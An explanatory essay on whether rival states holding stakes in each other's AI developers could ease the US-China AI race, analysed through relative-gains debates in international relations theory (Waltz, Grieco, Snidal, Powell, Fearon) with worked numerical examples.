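# Relative gains and cross-ownership: could a stake in a rival's AI offset the fear of losing the race?

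## What a stake in a rival's AI is meant to do, and why states might not be swayed

Cross-ownership is a proposal to make the international race to develop artificial intelligence less dangerous. Rival countries, or their citizens and investment funds, would hold shares in each other's AI developers, so each side would profit when the other succeeded. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if foreign powers could buy into an American company building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), they would have an alternative to competing with it "at all cost" or sabotaging it.

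The main objection comes from international relations. Its scholars distinguish absolute gains (what a state receives, regardless of what others receive) from relative gains (what it receives compared with its rival). If states care a great deal about relative gains, paying a state to accept its rival's lead may not work, however large the payment.

### How the stake works

Suppose that country A's leading developer will probably be the first to build AI far more capable than anything country B has. B could try to stop the developer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) mentions covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes.

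Suppose B now has a stake, meaning the fraction of the money from A's success that B would receive. If A's developer is worth $5 trillion and B's state investment fund and citizens together hold 20 percent of it, their shares are worth $1 trillion. An attack that wiped out half the developer's value would cost B $500 billion. Without the shares, B would face only the expense of the operation and whatever A did in return. If A also owns part of B's developer, A has the same reason not to attack B's laboratories.

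The stake restrains B only if B still holds the shares when it attacks. If B can quietly sell them the month before, it can attack without losing that money. The restraint therefore depends on the stake being hard to sell, as a block worth a trillion dollars probably would be.

Companies already buy stakes in their rivals. *Cross Ownership* (2025) gives the example of Amazon, which took 16 percent of the London food-delivery company Deliveroo before its 2021 stock exchange listing, and describes substantial cross-ownership among Chinese carmakers and among Indian video-streaming services. Competition authorities tend to be wary of such holdings, because a firm that owns part of a competitor has less reason to undercut it. Weaker competition between firms can hurt customers, but it is the whole reason for nuclear powers to hold stakes in each other's AI.

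The more familiar way to deter an attack is to threaten retaliation. For that to work, A must be able to identify the attacker, must still be able to hit back, and must convince B that it would, even if doing so hurt A too. A fall in the share price would cost B its $500 billion without any of these conditions, even if A never identified the attacker. B can also profit from not attacking, because its shares pay out if A's project succeeds, whereas a country that yields to a threat only avoids retaliation.

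The most B can lose through its shares is what they are worth, whereas nuclear retaliation could destroy its cities. A stake therefore looks more like a supplement to deterrence than a replacement.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, whereas cross-ownership is meant to prevent sabotage. They expect states to disable a rival's AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage, and they think this prospect would deter anyone from trying for a monopoly.

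### Richer and less safe

Suppose countries A and B each have a national income of 100 and armed forces strong enough to keep the other from coercing them. A's developer succeeds and earns profits of 100 a year. B owns 30 percent of the developer, so B's income rises to 130 and A's to 170. But A can also use the AI to track B's submarines and shut down its military communications, so B can no longer count on being able to strike back in a war. The next time they quarrel over a shipping lane, B has to give way.

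If B had wrecked the project, both countries would have stayed at 100, with their forces intact. By holding back, B gains 30 in absolute terms but falls 40 behind A in income, and much further behind in its ability to defend itself. A larger stake would narrow only the income gap. At 50 percent, both countries would have 150, but A would still know where the submarines were.

Neorealists think a government might turn down a 30 percent rise in national income for this reason. Neorealism, founded by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, is the theory that states without a common government must provide for their own security and therefore watch the distribution of power. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, himself a prominent realist, traces Waltz's theory to two assumptions. The first is that states are the main actors in a condition of anarchy, which in this field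 means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them. The second is that states' primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduced that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals.

On this view, B cares about money, but mostly after safety, because a government that can no longer refuse its neighbor's demands may also lose control of its dividends.

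How much B should worry depends on how large A's lead could become. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder would be able to keep that position indefinitely. They say other governments most fear "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten their country's survival. They also doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage, because A would need a series of difficult technical achievements to reduce the harm it could expect from a retaliatory strike to something short of disaster.

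But B has to act on what it believes at the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government in Beijing could reasonably believe him. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out, and that a country that falls behind during the race has a strong incentive to attack the leader before it is too late.

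As A pulls ahead, B's stake in A's developer becomes more valuable, so B has more to lose by attacking. However, A's lead also makes B more afraid. If A's AI is mainly a commercial success, the value of the stake could easily outweigh that fear, but if it looks like a route to domination, B may decide that staying independent is worth losing a trillion dollars.

### Shareholders with courts and shareholders without

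The comparison with Amazon and Deliveroo fails here. If Deliveroo had driven every competitor out of London, Amazon would have collected its share of the profits and gone on with its other business. Deliveroo could not have used its new strength to seize Amazon's warehouses, because police and courts protect Amazon itself as well as its stake in Deliveroo.

If state B owns part of a company in state A, it has at best half of this protection. A's courts might enforce B's claim to dividends. Bostrom's proposal relies on this because he regards property law as better established, and perhaps more trustworthy, than a new body created for AI. But no court can stop A from blockading B or dictating its foreign policy, and even the dividends depend on A's own courts.

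A decisive lead would make B more dependent on A's goodwill, just when A had the least need of B's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a state with such an advantage as able to turn international anarchy into hierarchy. A would then be the authority over B. Patell and Guest note that sums that look very large today may look trivial later if powerful AI brings enormous economic growth. A penalty big enough to hold A to its promises now might therefore be too small once A has won.

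Governments also decide who may invest, and they are currently moving away from cross-ownership. On October 22, 2026, the US Treasury proposed wider limits on American investment in Chinese AI, supercomputing and other advanced technologies. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, quote Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that capital can speed up militarily useful capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), sees the proposal as confirmation that technological rivalry with China sets hard limits on Trump's appetite for deals.

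China has also tightened its rules. According to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026), new regulations give Beijing broader powers to review cross-border movements of capital, technology and staff, and China has blocked the American company Meta from buying the AI startup Manus. When the two governments do consider owning stakes in AI companies, they look to domestic ones. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI and other American laboratories, while a Chinese state-backed fund was close to investing in the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

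Singleton's worry applies more to purchases of newly issued shares, which give the developer money to spend on chips and researchers. An investor who buys existing shares from another shareholder gets the same claim on future profits, but the developer receives nothing directly. The Treasury's proposal would leave out many financial investments, including stock purchases, so it would not prevent all cross-ownership. These policies are decent evidence that officials fear strengthening a rival, but much weaker evidence about whether a country that already owned a large stake would hold back from sabotage, because neither government has been in that position.

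### Sabotaging a rival and racing it

So far B has had to choose between attacking A's project and leaving it alone, but B could also build its own. A stake might influence both whether B attacks and whether it builds, though not equally.

In the earlier example, A's developer earns 100 a year and B owns 30 percent of it, so B loses 30 a year if it destroys the project. If B instead builds a competing developer and wins half the business, each company earns 50. B then receives 15 from its stake in A's company and 50 from its own, a total of 65 before the cost of building. If A owns 30 percent of B's company in return, A takes 15 of B's earnings and B's total falls to 50, which is still more than the 30 it would have received by not competing.

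Racing can bring B money as well as security, while sabotage brings only security and requires B to give up its dividends. A modest stake could therefore discourage sabotage but do little to discourage racing. It might even push a frightened government from sabotage toward racing, since building its own laboratory narrows the gap without destroying the value of its shares.

The financial motive for racing disappears if each country owns half of the other's developer. B then receives half of all the profits no matter whose company earns them, so it has no financial reason to take business from A. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of rivals deciding when to release AGI, likewise finds that an equal split removes the incentive to rush. But B's submarines are still exposed if A reaches AGI first. Bostrom accepts that a country such as China might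 pursue its own AGI even if it had invested heavily in the American one and trusted the United States to respect its property. He thinks the shares might still reduce, "at the margins", the urgency or scale of the rival effort.

B could run a large AI program and still test its systems carefully, so racing need not be reckless. The danger comes when B skips the tests because it cannot bear to finish second, and a stake would reduce that danger only if it made second place more bearable.

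### Whose shares, and whose decision?

Real countries contain many actors with separate finances and different goals, but the argument so far treats each country as a single actor. Neorealists do much the same, and it keeps the arithmetic simple.

B may not care that a private company builds A's AI while A's government commands the army. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. In that research, Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state. If B sees the developer as an arm of A's government, owning part of the developer will not reassure B much about what the rest of that government intends.

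In B, the people who own the shares may have no say over sabotage. An intelligence service planning a cyberattack does not receive the dividends and may care little about a pension fund's losses. Bostrom sees an opportunity in private ownership, because members of a rival's political and economic elite could invest personally and would then have their own reasons to oppose hostile action. This could well make the stake more effective than its share of national income suggests. But a leader whose family fortune is invested in A's developer could also hold back when B's security requires action, and a suspicious military might not let such a leader decide.

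## 1979 to 1988: Waltz, Grieco and the claim that states watch the gap

The idea that a rival's lead can cancel out a state's own profits goes back to a few lines in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In 1988 another American political scientist, Joseph Grieco, expressed it as a formula. He also noted that the state that gains more can remedy the problem by compensating the state that gains less. A stake in a rival's AI developer is roughly this kind of compensation.

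### Waltz's question

Waltz starts from anarchy, where a state has only itself and its allies to protect it. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco quotes him as calling security "the highest end" under anarchy.

Waltz thought uncertainty about the future could get in the way of cooperation even if neither side had a hostile character or any immediate plan to do harm. A government may be on good terms with its neighbor now, but it doesn't know who will rule the neighbor in twenty years or what they will want.

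When two insecure states could both profit from an agreement, Waltz argues that each has to ask "Who will gain more?" rather than "Will both of us gain?" His example is a gain divided two to one. If the agreement is worth $300 billion, one state gets $200 billion and the other gets $100 billion. The second state is richer than before, but the first has gained $100 billion more, which it could spend on an army. Waltz warns that the first state may use this money to damage or destroy the second.

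Waltz's argument requires only that the neighbor might do this and that a government takes the possibility seriously. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it leaves out how much weight the government should give that possibility. Canada, for example, doesn't refuse every trade deal that benefits the United States more.

### Keohane's answer: the trouble is cheating

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) was the main work on the other side. Keohane belonged to the neoliberal institutionalist school, which holds that international institutions can help self-interested states cooperate even under anarchy. He accepted much of realism but set out to show that its pessimism about cooperation did not follow from its own assumptions.

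He and his allies relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Suppose two countries agree to lower their tariffs. Both gain if both keep the agreement, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariffs while the other opened its market. Each knows that the other has the same incentive, so neither opens. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, traces the difficulty to sovereignty, because states that cannot give up final control over their conduct cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises.

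If cheating is the problem, countries that expect to deal with each other for decades can deter it, because they can punish a cheat later. Institutions can also monitor their members. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay critical of both schools, quotes a later article in which Keohane and Lisa Martin credit institutions with providing information, making deals easier to reach and making commitments more credible.

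With cross-ownership, country A could cheat by seizing country B's shares or hiding the profits from B. An institutionalist would suggest outside auditors, or perhaps assets held in a third country that B could claim if A broke its word. These measures would protect B's dividends but not B's security.

Keohane did allow that relative gains might obstruct cooperation if states were pursuing "positional goods" such as status, which one state can have more of only if another has less. Charles Lipson, another institutionalist, expected states to care about relative gains in security relationships but not elsewhere. A race for militarily decisive AI would seem to count as a security relationship, so the two schools may disagree less about AI than they did about trade.

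### Grieco's formula

Grieco argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood anarchy by taking it to mean only that nobody enforces agreements. For realists, it also means that nobody protects a state from being conquered, so a state has to care how strong its partners become, even if they never cheat.

He wrote this down as a formula for a state's utility, meaning how good an outcome is from that state's point of view:

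U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's, so W − V is the gap between them. The state's sensitivity to gaps, k, is how much it dislikes each unit by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. In the institutionalists' model, k is zero, so the state's utility is V.

Suppose a trade agreement would give B 30 and A 50, and without it both would get nothing. The gap is 20. If B's k is 0.5, its utility is 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20, and it signs. If B's k is 2, its utility is 30 − 2 × 20 = −10, and it refuses, giving up a gain of 30.

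At the higher k, B would refuse even if it were certain that A would keep every promise. Auditors and courts can't help, because B objects to the agreement itself. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock, meaning that a player prefers mutual refusal to mutual cooperation. Grieco argued that a situation may look like a prisoner's dilemma to someone counting only absolute gains but be Deadlock to the governments involved.

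The formula also implies that, if both get zero without an agreement, B signs as long as its payoff is at least k/(1 + k) of A's. When k is 1, B needs half of what A gets, so it would just about accept Waltz's two-to-one division. When k is 4, it needs 80 percent. B accepts an equal division however large k is.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula doesn't match Grieco's prose, which said that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more. Lieshout tried payoffs of 25 for the state and 60 for its partner, with a k of 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state cooperates even though its partner gets more than twice as much. Lieshout took this as a reason to reject the formula, but it seems at least as good a reason to reject the prose, since a state that accepted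 no gap in a partner's favour could hardly trade with anyone.

Lieshout's other, more serious complaint is that Grieco did not say clearly what happens if the state refuses. A country may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance, but join anyway because a third country would otherwise destroy it. Similarly, B's answer to an offer of shares depends on whether it can stop A. If A will build its AI regardless, B will be behind either way and is better off with the shares, so even strong concern about the gap gives it no reason to refuse them. The relative-gains objection applies when B has a real chance of preventing A's lead, by sabotage for example, and the shares are meant to persuade it not to try.

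When A is ahead, the formula oddly makes its utility rise with the gap, as if A enjoyed B's disadvantage. Grieco insisted that most realists do not see states this way. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear falling behind, and said that only some also want to pull ahead. A defensive government could be content with equality. One that wanted superiority for its own sake would have little reason to offer its rival a large stake.

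### What makes a state more sensitive

Grieco said that k is always above zero, even between allies, but he expected it to vary a great deal. He thought it would be low among long-standing allies who face a common enemy, and lowest in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a security community, a group of countries with real assurance that they will not fight each other. Deutsch's examples were the United States and Canada, and Norway and Sweden.

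A state's sensitivity, k, is higher if its partner is an old adversary or if its own relative power has been declining. It is also higher if the partner can easily turn the gains into military strength or carry an advantage from one field into others. A country that earns more from selling furniture must still decide to spend the money on weapons, while one that earns more from AI may already have much of what it needs for better weapons and better intelligence.

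By these standards, k should be high between the United States and China. Lieshout adds that states are less sensitive to gaps when one is much stronger than the other, but these two countries are close enough in strength for a gap to matter.

Grieco compared k to the "defense coefficient" of Lewis Richardson, an early mathematical student of arms races. Richardson's coefficient measures how strongly a state believes that it must match each increase in a rival's arsenal. Both numbers represent fear but don't explain where it comes from. Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell published formal replies between 1991 and 1993 that addressed whether k should be assumed at all or derived from the threat of war.

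### The evidence from trade

Grieco wanted to test realism where it was least likely to succeed. He reasoned that if relative gains mattered even in economic dealings between rich Western countries, most of them military allies, realism would have passed a hard test. By the same logic, a hard test for institutionalism would be military dealings between East and West.

Grieco published the results in 1990 in a book, *Cooperation among Nations*. It covers the Tokyo Round, trade negotiations that ran from 1973 to 1979 and produced six codes on non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to imports such as product standards and slow licensing. He assessed how well the codes worked from 1980 to 1987 by whether members followed the rules, settled their disputes and agreed on new rules. He paid particular attention to the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

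The results varied widely. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, an unsigned set of study notes, the codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well, as did the rules on countervailing duties (tariffs that offset a foreign government's subsidies). The codes on technical standards, government purchasing and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) had middling results, and the rules on subsidies themselves largely failed.

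Grieco attributed much of this to how the Europeans saw their share of the gains. They cooperated closely with the Americans on customs valuation, dumping and countervailing duties, where they were satisfied with the balance of gains. They resisted on technical standards, government purchasing and subsidies, where they thought the United States would gain disproportionately.

Government purchasing is the clearest case. The Americans wanted to extend the code to state-owned companies. Europe had many and the United States had few, so the extension would have opened much European business to American sellers and offered little in return. The Europeans refused, even though they were already gaining a lot from the code in absolute terms. On dumping, Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close a loophole because they preferred weak rules for all to a deal that would have let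 the Americans and Europeans keep their existing pricing systems while barring everyone else from creating new ones.

The institutionalists' predictions did badly. They expected frequent meetings to help, but the committees on subsidies and government purchasing were the most active and among the least effective. They expected small groups to do better, but the purchasing code had the fewest members and only mixed success. They also expected advanced democracies to cooperate, but the subsidies code failed even though it included as many of them as the customs code.

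This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Committees may meet more often because their members are quarreling, which would make the meetings a symptom of the failure. On subsidies, the Europeans expected American gains to come directly at the expense of their own farmers and exporters, so a government that cared only about absolute gains would have resisted too. Even the refusal over state-owned companies looks a lot like ordinary bargaining, in which a negotiator withholds a concession until the other side offers something for it. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further and argues that the whole dispute is about what to assume states want, which observing their behavior cannot resolve.

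In the Tokyo Round, allies argued over the division of gains even though none of them feared invasion. But they stayed in the codes, and several of the codes worked. A moderate k fits this record better than a very high one.

### Paying the state that gains less

Grieco thought states could still cooperate. He expected them to look for agreements with roughly balanced gains. One way to balance the gains is a side payment, in which the partner that gains more compensates the partner that gains less.

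Most of Grieco's examples come from Western Europe. An attempt at monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy believed they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the benefit. The designers of its successor, the European Monetary System, tried to spread the gains and losses more evenly, and Italy and Ireland received special subsidies for joining. In talks between 1968 and 1970 on Nordek, a planned Nordic economic union, Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry, which helped win Norway over. West Germany also ran "offset" programs to reduce the foreign-currency cost to the United States of keeping troops there.

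Under Grieco's formula, a small side payment can be enough to secure a deal. In the trade example, B gets 30, A gets 50, and B refuses because its k is 2. If A gives B 5, B has 35 and A has 45, so the gap shrinks by 10, twice the size of the payment. B's utility rises from −10 to 35 − 2 × 10 = 15, and it accepts. If B's k were 0.5, the same payment would raise its utility by only 10. Each unit A transfers raises B's utility by 1 + 2k, so the same payment has a larger effect on governments that care more about the gap.

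This is encouraging for cross-ownership. A stake even has an advantage over Sweden's development bank, because the payment grows automatically if A's developer does better than anyone expected.

But the arithmetic works because everything in the example can be transferred. Norway worried about its industries, and Swedish money could build them up. If B worries that A can find B's submarines, A can pay B and still keep that ability. The countries in Grieco's examples also had little reason to fear each other's armies, so they had no comparable military advantage to leave out of the bargain.

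According to Knowt, Grieco recommended that agreements include escape clauses, so that a state can commit knowing it can leave or renegotiate if the gaps become dangerous. An escape clause for a stake in a rival's AI would make a nervous government willing to accept the shares, but it would also let that government sell them before an attack.

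## 1991 to 1993: Snidal and Powell on when relative gains matter

In 1991 the political scientists Duncan Snidal, of the University of Chicago, and Robert Powell, of the University of California, Berkeley, published different answers to Grieco's version of realism. Snidal granted that states might care about relative gains and worked out how much cooperation this would prevent. Powell assumed that states want only to get as much as they can for themselves, and asked when they would still worry about relative gains.

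If Snidal is right, whether country B would settle for a stake in country A's developer depends a lot on how many serious rivals B has. If Powell is right, it depends on how much A would lose by using force, which is probably the more important question for AI.

### Two rivals and nobody else

Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) starts with contests in which winning matters more than doing well. In an election, for example, a candidate with ten million votes loses to one with eleven million, and would have been better off with two million votes against an opponent's one million.

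States presumably aren't quite like candidates, since a country can enjoy being rich even in second place. A simple way to represent a state that cares about both absolute and relative gains is to subtract a fraction, r, of its rival's payoff from its own. If r is 0, the state cares only about absolute gains, and if r is 1, it cares only about the gap. Grieco's k converts to r when divided by 1 + k, so a k of 1 becomes an r of 0.5.

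Suppose two countries each decide whether to share their research or keep it secret. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not Snidal's. The last three columns give the value of each outcome to A as r rises.

| What the countries do | Payoffs (A, B) | Value to A if r = 0 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A keeps secrets, B shares | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
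| Both keep secrets | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A shares, B keeps secrets | 0, 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

When r is 0, A does better by sharing if B shares, because it gets 4 instead of 3. The two countries need only enough trust to get started. When r is 0.5, A does better by keeping secrets whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B shares, and 1 instead of −1.5 if B doesn't. B reasons the same way, so both keep secrets and get 1, although each would get 2 if both shared. Concern about the gap has turned the situation into a prisoner's dilemma.

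When r is 1, the game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A does no better when both countries share than when both keep secrets, so the two countries gain nothing by cooperating.

In this example, even a fairly mild concern about the gap (r above 0.25) creates the dilemma, because exploiting a trusting partner was already tempting. If A got only 1 for keeping secrets while B shared, A would keep sharing until r passed 0.75, equivalent to a k of 3. Snidal concluded that concern for relative gains has much less effect when the absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma.

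When they do, concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder. If A's payoff for exploiting B rises from 3 to 5, and B's for exploiting A does too, two countries that care only about absolute gains face a prisoner's dilemma. They can still cooperate if they meet every year and each shares for as long as the other does, provided next year matters to them at least a third as much as this year. With r at 0.5, next year has to matter at least three quarters as much. With r at 1, the arrangement fails however patient they are, because neither country values continued cooperation more than its end, so the threat of ending it doesn't deter them.

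Snidal largely agreed with the realists about a world of only two states. He thought relative gains were a good reason to treat anarchy in that case as a prisoner's dilemma.

### Adding a third country

The agreement changes when there are more than two competitors. The earlier trade deal gives A 50 and B 30. B's k is 2, so its r is two thirds. If A is B's only rival, the deal is worth 30 − (2/3 × 50) = −3.3 to B, so B refuses.

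If we add a country C that has no part in the deal and gains nothing from it, the average gain of B's two rivals is 25. If B compares itself with that average, the deal is worth 30 − (2/3 × 25) = 13.3 to B, so B signs. With ten rivals, nine of them outside the deal, it is worth 26.7, close to the 30 it would be worth if B ignored relative gains.

B still falls behind A by as much as before, but it also pulls ahead of every other country, and that lead is worth more when more countries are outside the deal. Refusing can even be dangerous. If B walks away and A gives C the same terms, B gets nothing while its rivals average 40, and B's utility is −26.7. Concern for its position may therefore lead a government to sign an unequal deal.

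Snidal thought relative gains might still affect which states make deals with each other when a small number of states dominate international politics.

Suppose six countries had AI developers of roughly similar strength and the leading one sold shares to foreigners. A country that refused to buy would miss out on dividends that four others received. It might buy for that reason alone, even if it disliked helping the leader. A contest between the United States and China is much closer to the two-state case, where the relative-gains objection to buying a stake applies in full. Cross-ownership may therefore be more acceptable to the countries whose cooperation matters less.

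### Why a state that wants only money would watch the gap

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to the way each school explained behavior by giving states different preferences.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares the problem to the economics of the firm. Economists assume that a monopolist and a shop with ten competitors both want the most profit, and they explain the monopolist's higher price by what the market lets each of them do, not by greed. Powell treated states the same way, holding their preferences fixed and changing the constraints they face.

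Powell's model has two states, and each cares only about maximizing its own total gain. In the first period, they can make an exchange that benefits both. In the second, the state that gained more may attack the other.

In an invented example, the same trade deal gives A 50 and B 30. In the second period, each country has an income of 100 if there is peace. If there is war, the winner takes both incomes, 200 in all, and each side bears the cost of fighting. Without the deal, the two countries are equally strong, so A would win half the time. Attacking would bring A 100 on average, minus the cost of war, which is always less than the 100 it would have in peace.

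With the deal, A is 20 ahead. Suppose this makes it strong enough to win three wars out of four. An attack now brings A 150 on average, minus the cost.

If each side would lose 60 in a war, A would end up with 90 by attacking and 100 by staying at peace, so it doesn't attack. B collects 30 from the deal and 100 afterward, for a total of 130, compared with 100 without the deal. So B signs and has no reason to care that A got more.

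If war costs each side only 10, A attacks because it would get 140 by doing so. B still collects its 30, but it expects only 40 in the second period (50 from the war, minus the cost of 10), for a total of 70. B refuses the deal because it keeps 100 without it.

In both cases, B wants as much money as possible over the two periods. B refuses because A's lead in the first period would cause B an absolute loss in the second. An observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that B was willing to make itself poorer to keep A from getting ahead.

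The same numbers help show how much weight a government should give to the mere possibility that its neighbor will turn hostile, a question Waltz left open. If war would do little damage but B isn't sure that A would attack, the deal gives B a sure gain of 30 against a possible loss of 60 in the second period. B should sign if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. A Canadian government could reasonably put the chance of an American invasion far below that and sign.

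### From a fixed taste to a threshold

Grieco's k makes each extra unit of the gap equally unpleasant, but in this example the gap matters to B only once it is large enough for A to attack. If each unit of the gap adds 1.25 percentage points to A's chance of winning, A attacks only when the gap is larger than 0.4 times the cost of war. B can therefore ignore a gap of up to 24 when war costs 60, but only up to 4 when it costs 10. If a new technology doubled the military value of each unit, both limits would fall by half.

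A government could therefore sign unequal deals for decades and then refuse one that looked no worse than the others, because weapons had changed. Its trading record would be a poor guide to how it would react to a rival's AI. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws the general lesson from a 1994 article by Powell. Even if we assume that states care about relative gains, we still have to explain how much they care, and the explanation lies in their security environment.

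When countries lose little by fighting, the deal fails and both miss out on its gains. If A could make a binding promise not to attack, B would end with 130 and A with 150, compared with 100 each without a deal. But once A has gained its 50, it can expect 190 by attacking, so B has no reason to believe the promise. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that the other side will later have the power and the motive to break.

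*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Institutionalists usually say that a country which breaks its word will suffer for it later, but if A conquers B in the second period, B can't punish A in the third.

Fifteen years later, Powell (2006) returned to commitment problems and included among them disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967. The Golan Heights overlook northern Israel, so whoever holds them has the advantage in the next dispute. Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power may cause bargaining to break down and lead to war.

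A lead in AI could be like the Golan Heights, which give whoever holds them a military advantage. A stake in a rival's AI would then provide income but leave the rival with that advantage.

### What a stake changes in this picture

If Powell is right, the relative-gains objection to cross-ownership depends on whether AI lets one state dominate another without heavy losses. Suppose A has far better AI than B but would still lose several cities in a war with it. That prospect deters A enough that B can tolerate a very large gap, and B might as well enjoy the dividends from its stake. But if the AI can find B's submarines, A may lose almost nothing in a war, and even a small gap is dangerous.

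Splitting the money equally would protect B in the trade example, because A's advantage there came from its extra income, but it would not protect B from a lead that comes from the technology itself.

A's holdings in B could also increase what A would lose in a war. In the example where fighting loses A only 10, A attacks, as it would at any loss below 50. If the war would also destroy 40 worth of A's property in B, the total loss rises to 50 and A no longer gains by attacking. B's shares in A's developer do much less to restrain A, because A could cancel them. They mainly restrain B from sabotage. Calming both sides therefore requires holdings in both directions, and A's must be property that it would lose in a war and couldn't seize by winning. Factories might qualify if the fighting would wreck them, but a copy of an AI model probably wouldn't.

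Generous stakes raise a further difficulty. Powell (1996) related the probability of war to the disparity between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. When the disparity is small, a state that fought would win roughly what it already has, so fighting isn't worth the losses.

Suppose A's developer earns 100 and B's stake entitles B to 50, but A has become so powerful that it could keep 90 in a confrontation. A would gain 40 by breaking the agreement, minus the cost of the confrontation. If B's stake were only 20 percent, A would gain just 10, minus the same cost. A larger stake brings B closer to equality, which can only help under Grieco's formula. On this argument, it also gives A more reason to stop paying, at least if A has become powerful enough to take more than the agreement gives it. B might be better off with a modest stake that A will honor than with a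 50 percent stake that A won't.

### When the weaker side can arm

In the two-period example, B can only accept or refuse the deal, but a real government could also take the money and spend some of it on defense.

In Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a state can spend the wealth it gains from trade on schools and parks or on military technology. A state facing an extremely disadvantageous trade agreement may therefore prefer no trade, because of what the other state could eventually build. This suggests that B's answer should depend on whether it can keep up, as well as on the size of the gap.

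Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) directly models how each of two states divides its resources between arms and consumption and decides whether to attack. The poorer state can match the richer one's arms by spending a larger share of its income on them. In the earlier example where B owned 30 percent of A's developer, A had an income of 170 and B had 130. If A spent 10 percent of its income on arms, B could match it by spending about 13 percent.

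That result is encouraging for B if its dividends can buy what it needs, such as more submarines or work on its own AI program. But money helps less if A's advantage comes from an AI that A will not sell and B would need years to reproduce.

Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade*, combine the two problems. Their two countries are at peace and can trade, but each knows there is some chance of a future conflict and must decide how much to arm. Differences in their initial resources lead to differences in military power, which affect whether each country wants to trade. Because the countries arm during peacetime, they use resources to prepare for a conflict even if it never happens.

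Arming can also make peace less attractive. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use arms to deter attacks and seize territory, but arms also affect how they settle other disputes, so each state has a reason to build more even if it expects no war. The two can agree to limit this competition, but only to the point where any further limit would make one of them prefer to attack. Fearon calls this the "war constraint".

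The constraint can tighten as states arm. A state that spends heavily on deterrence has less left to enjoy in peacetime, which makes it more willing to gamble on a war that might end that spending. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which leaves the rival with less to enjoy too. Fearon distinguishes this from the standard security dilemma, in which peaceful states arm because they are unsure whether the other side wants their territory.

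Dividends should have the opposite effect. They make peace more valuable to B, so B has less reason to gamble on an attack, and A needs fewer arms to deter it. This may be the best argument these models offer for a stake. The effect doesn't require B to trust A's intentions, but it lasts only as long as the dividends keep coming, and it does nothing to stop A from attacking.

### Grieco's reply and the 1993 exchange

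Grieco answered both men in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), a set of criticisms and replies in the American Political Science Review. He criticized Snidal much more harshly, arguing that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument when he should have confronted it.

The result in the trade example depends on how B weighs its rivals. Adding C persuaded B to sign because B compared itself with their average, giving A and C equal weight. But if only A could invade, B may care little about how it compares with C. Suppose B gives A 90 percent of the weight and C the remaining 10. The deal is then worth 30 − (2/3 × 45) = 0 to B, and with any more weight on A, B refuses. Adding a hundred other countries wouldn't make B more willing to sign if B gave them no weight.

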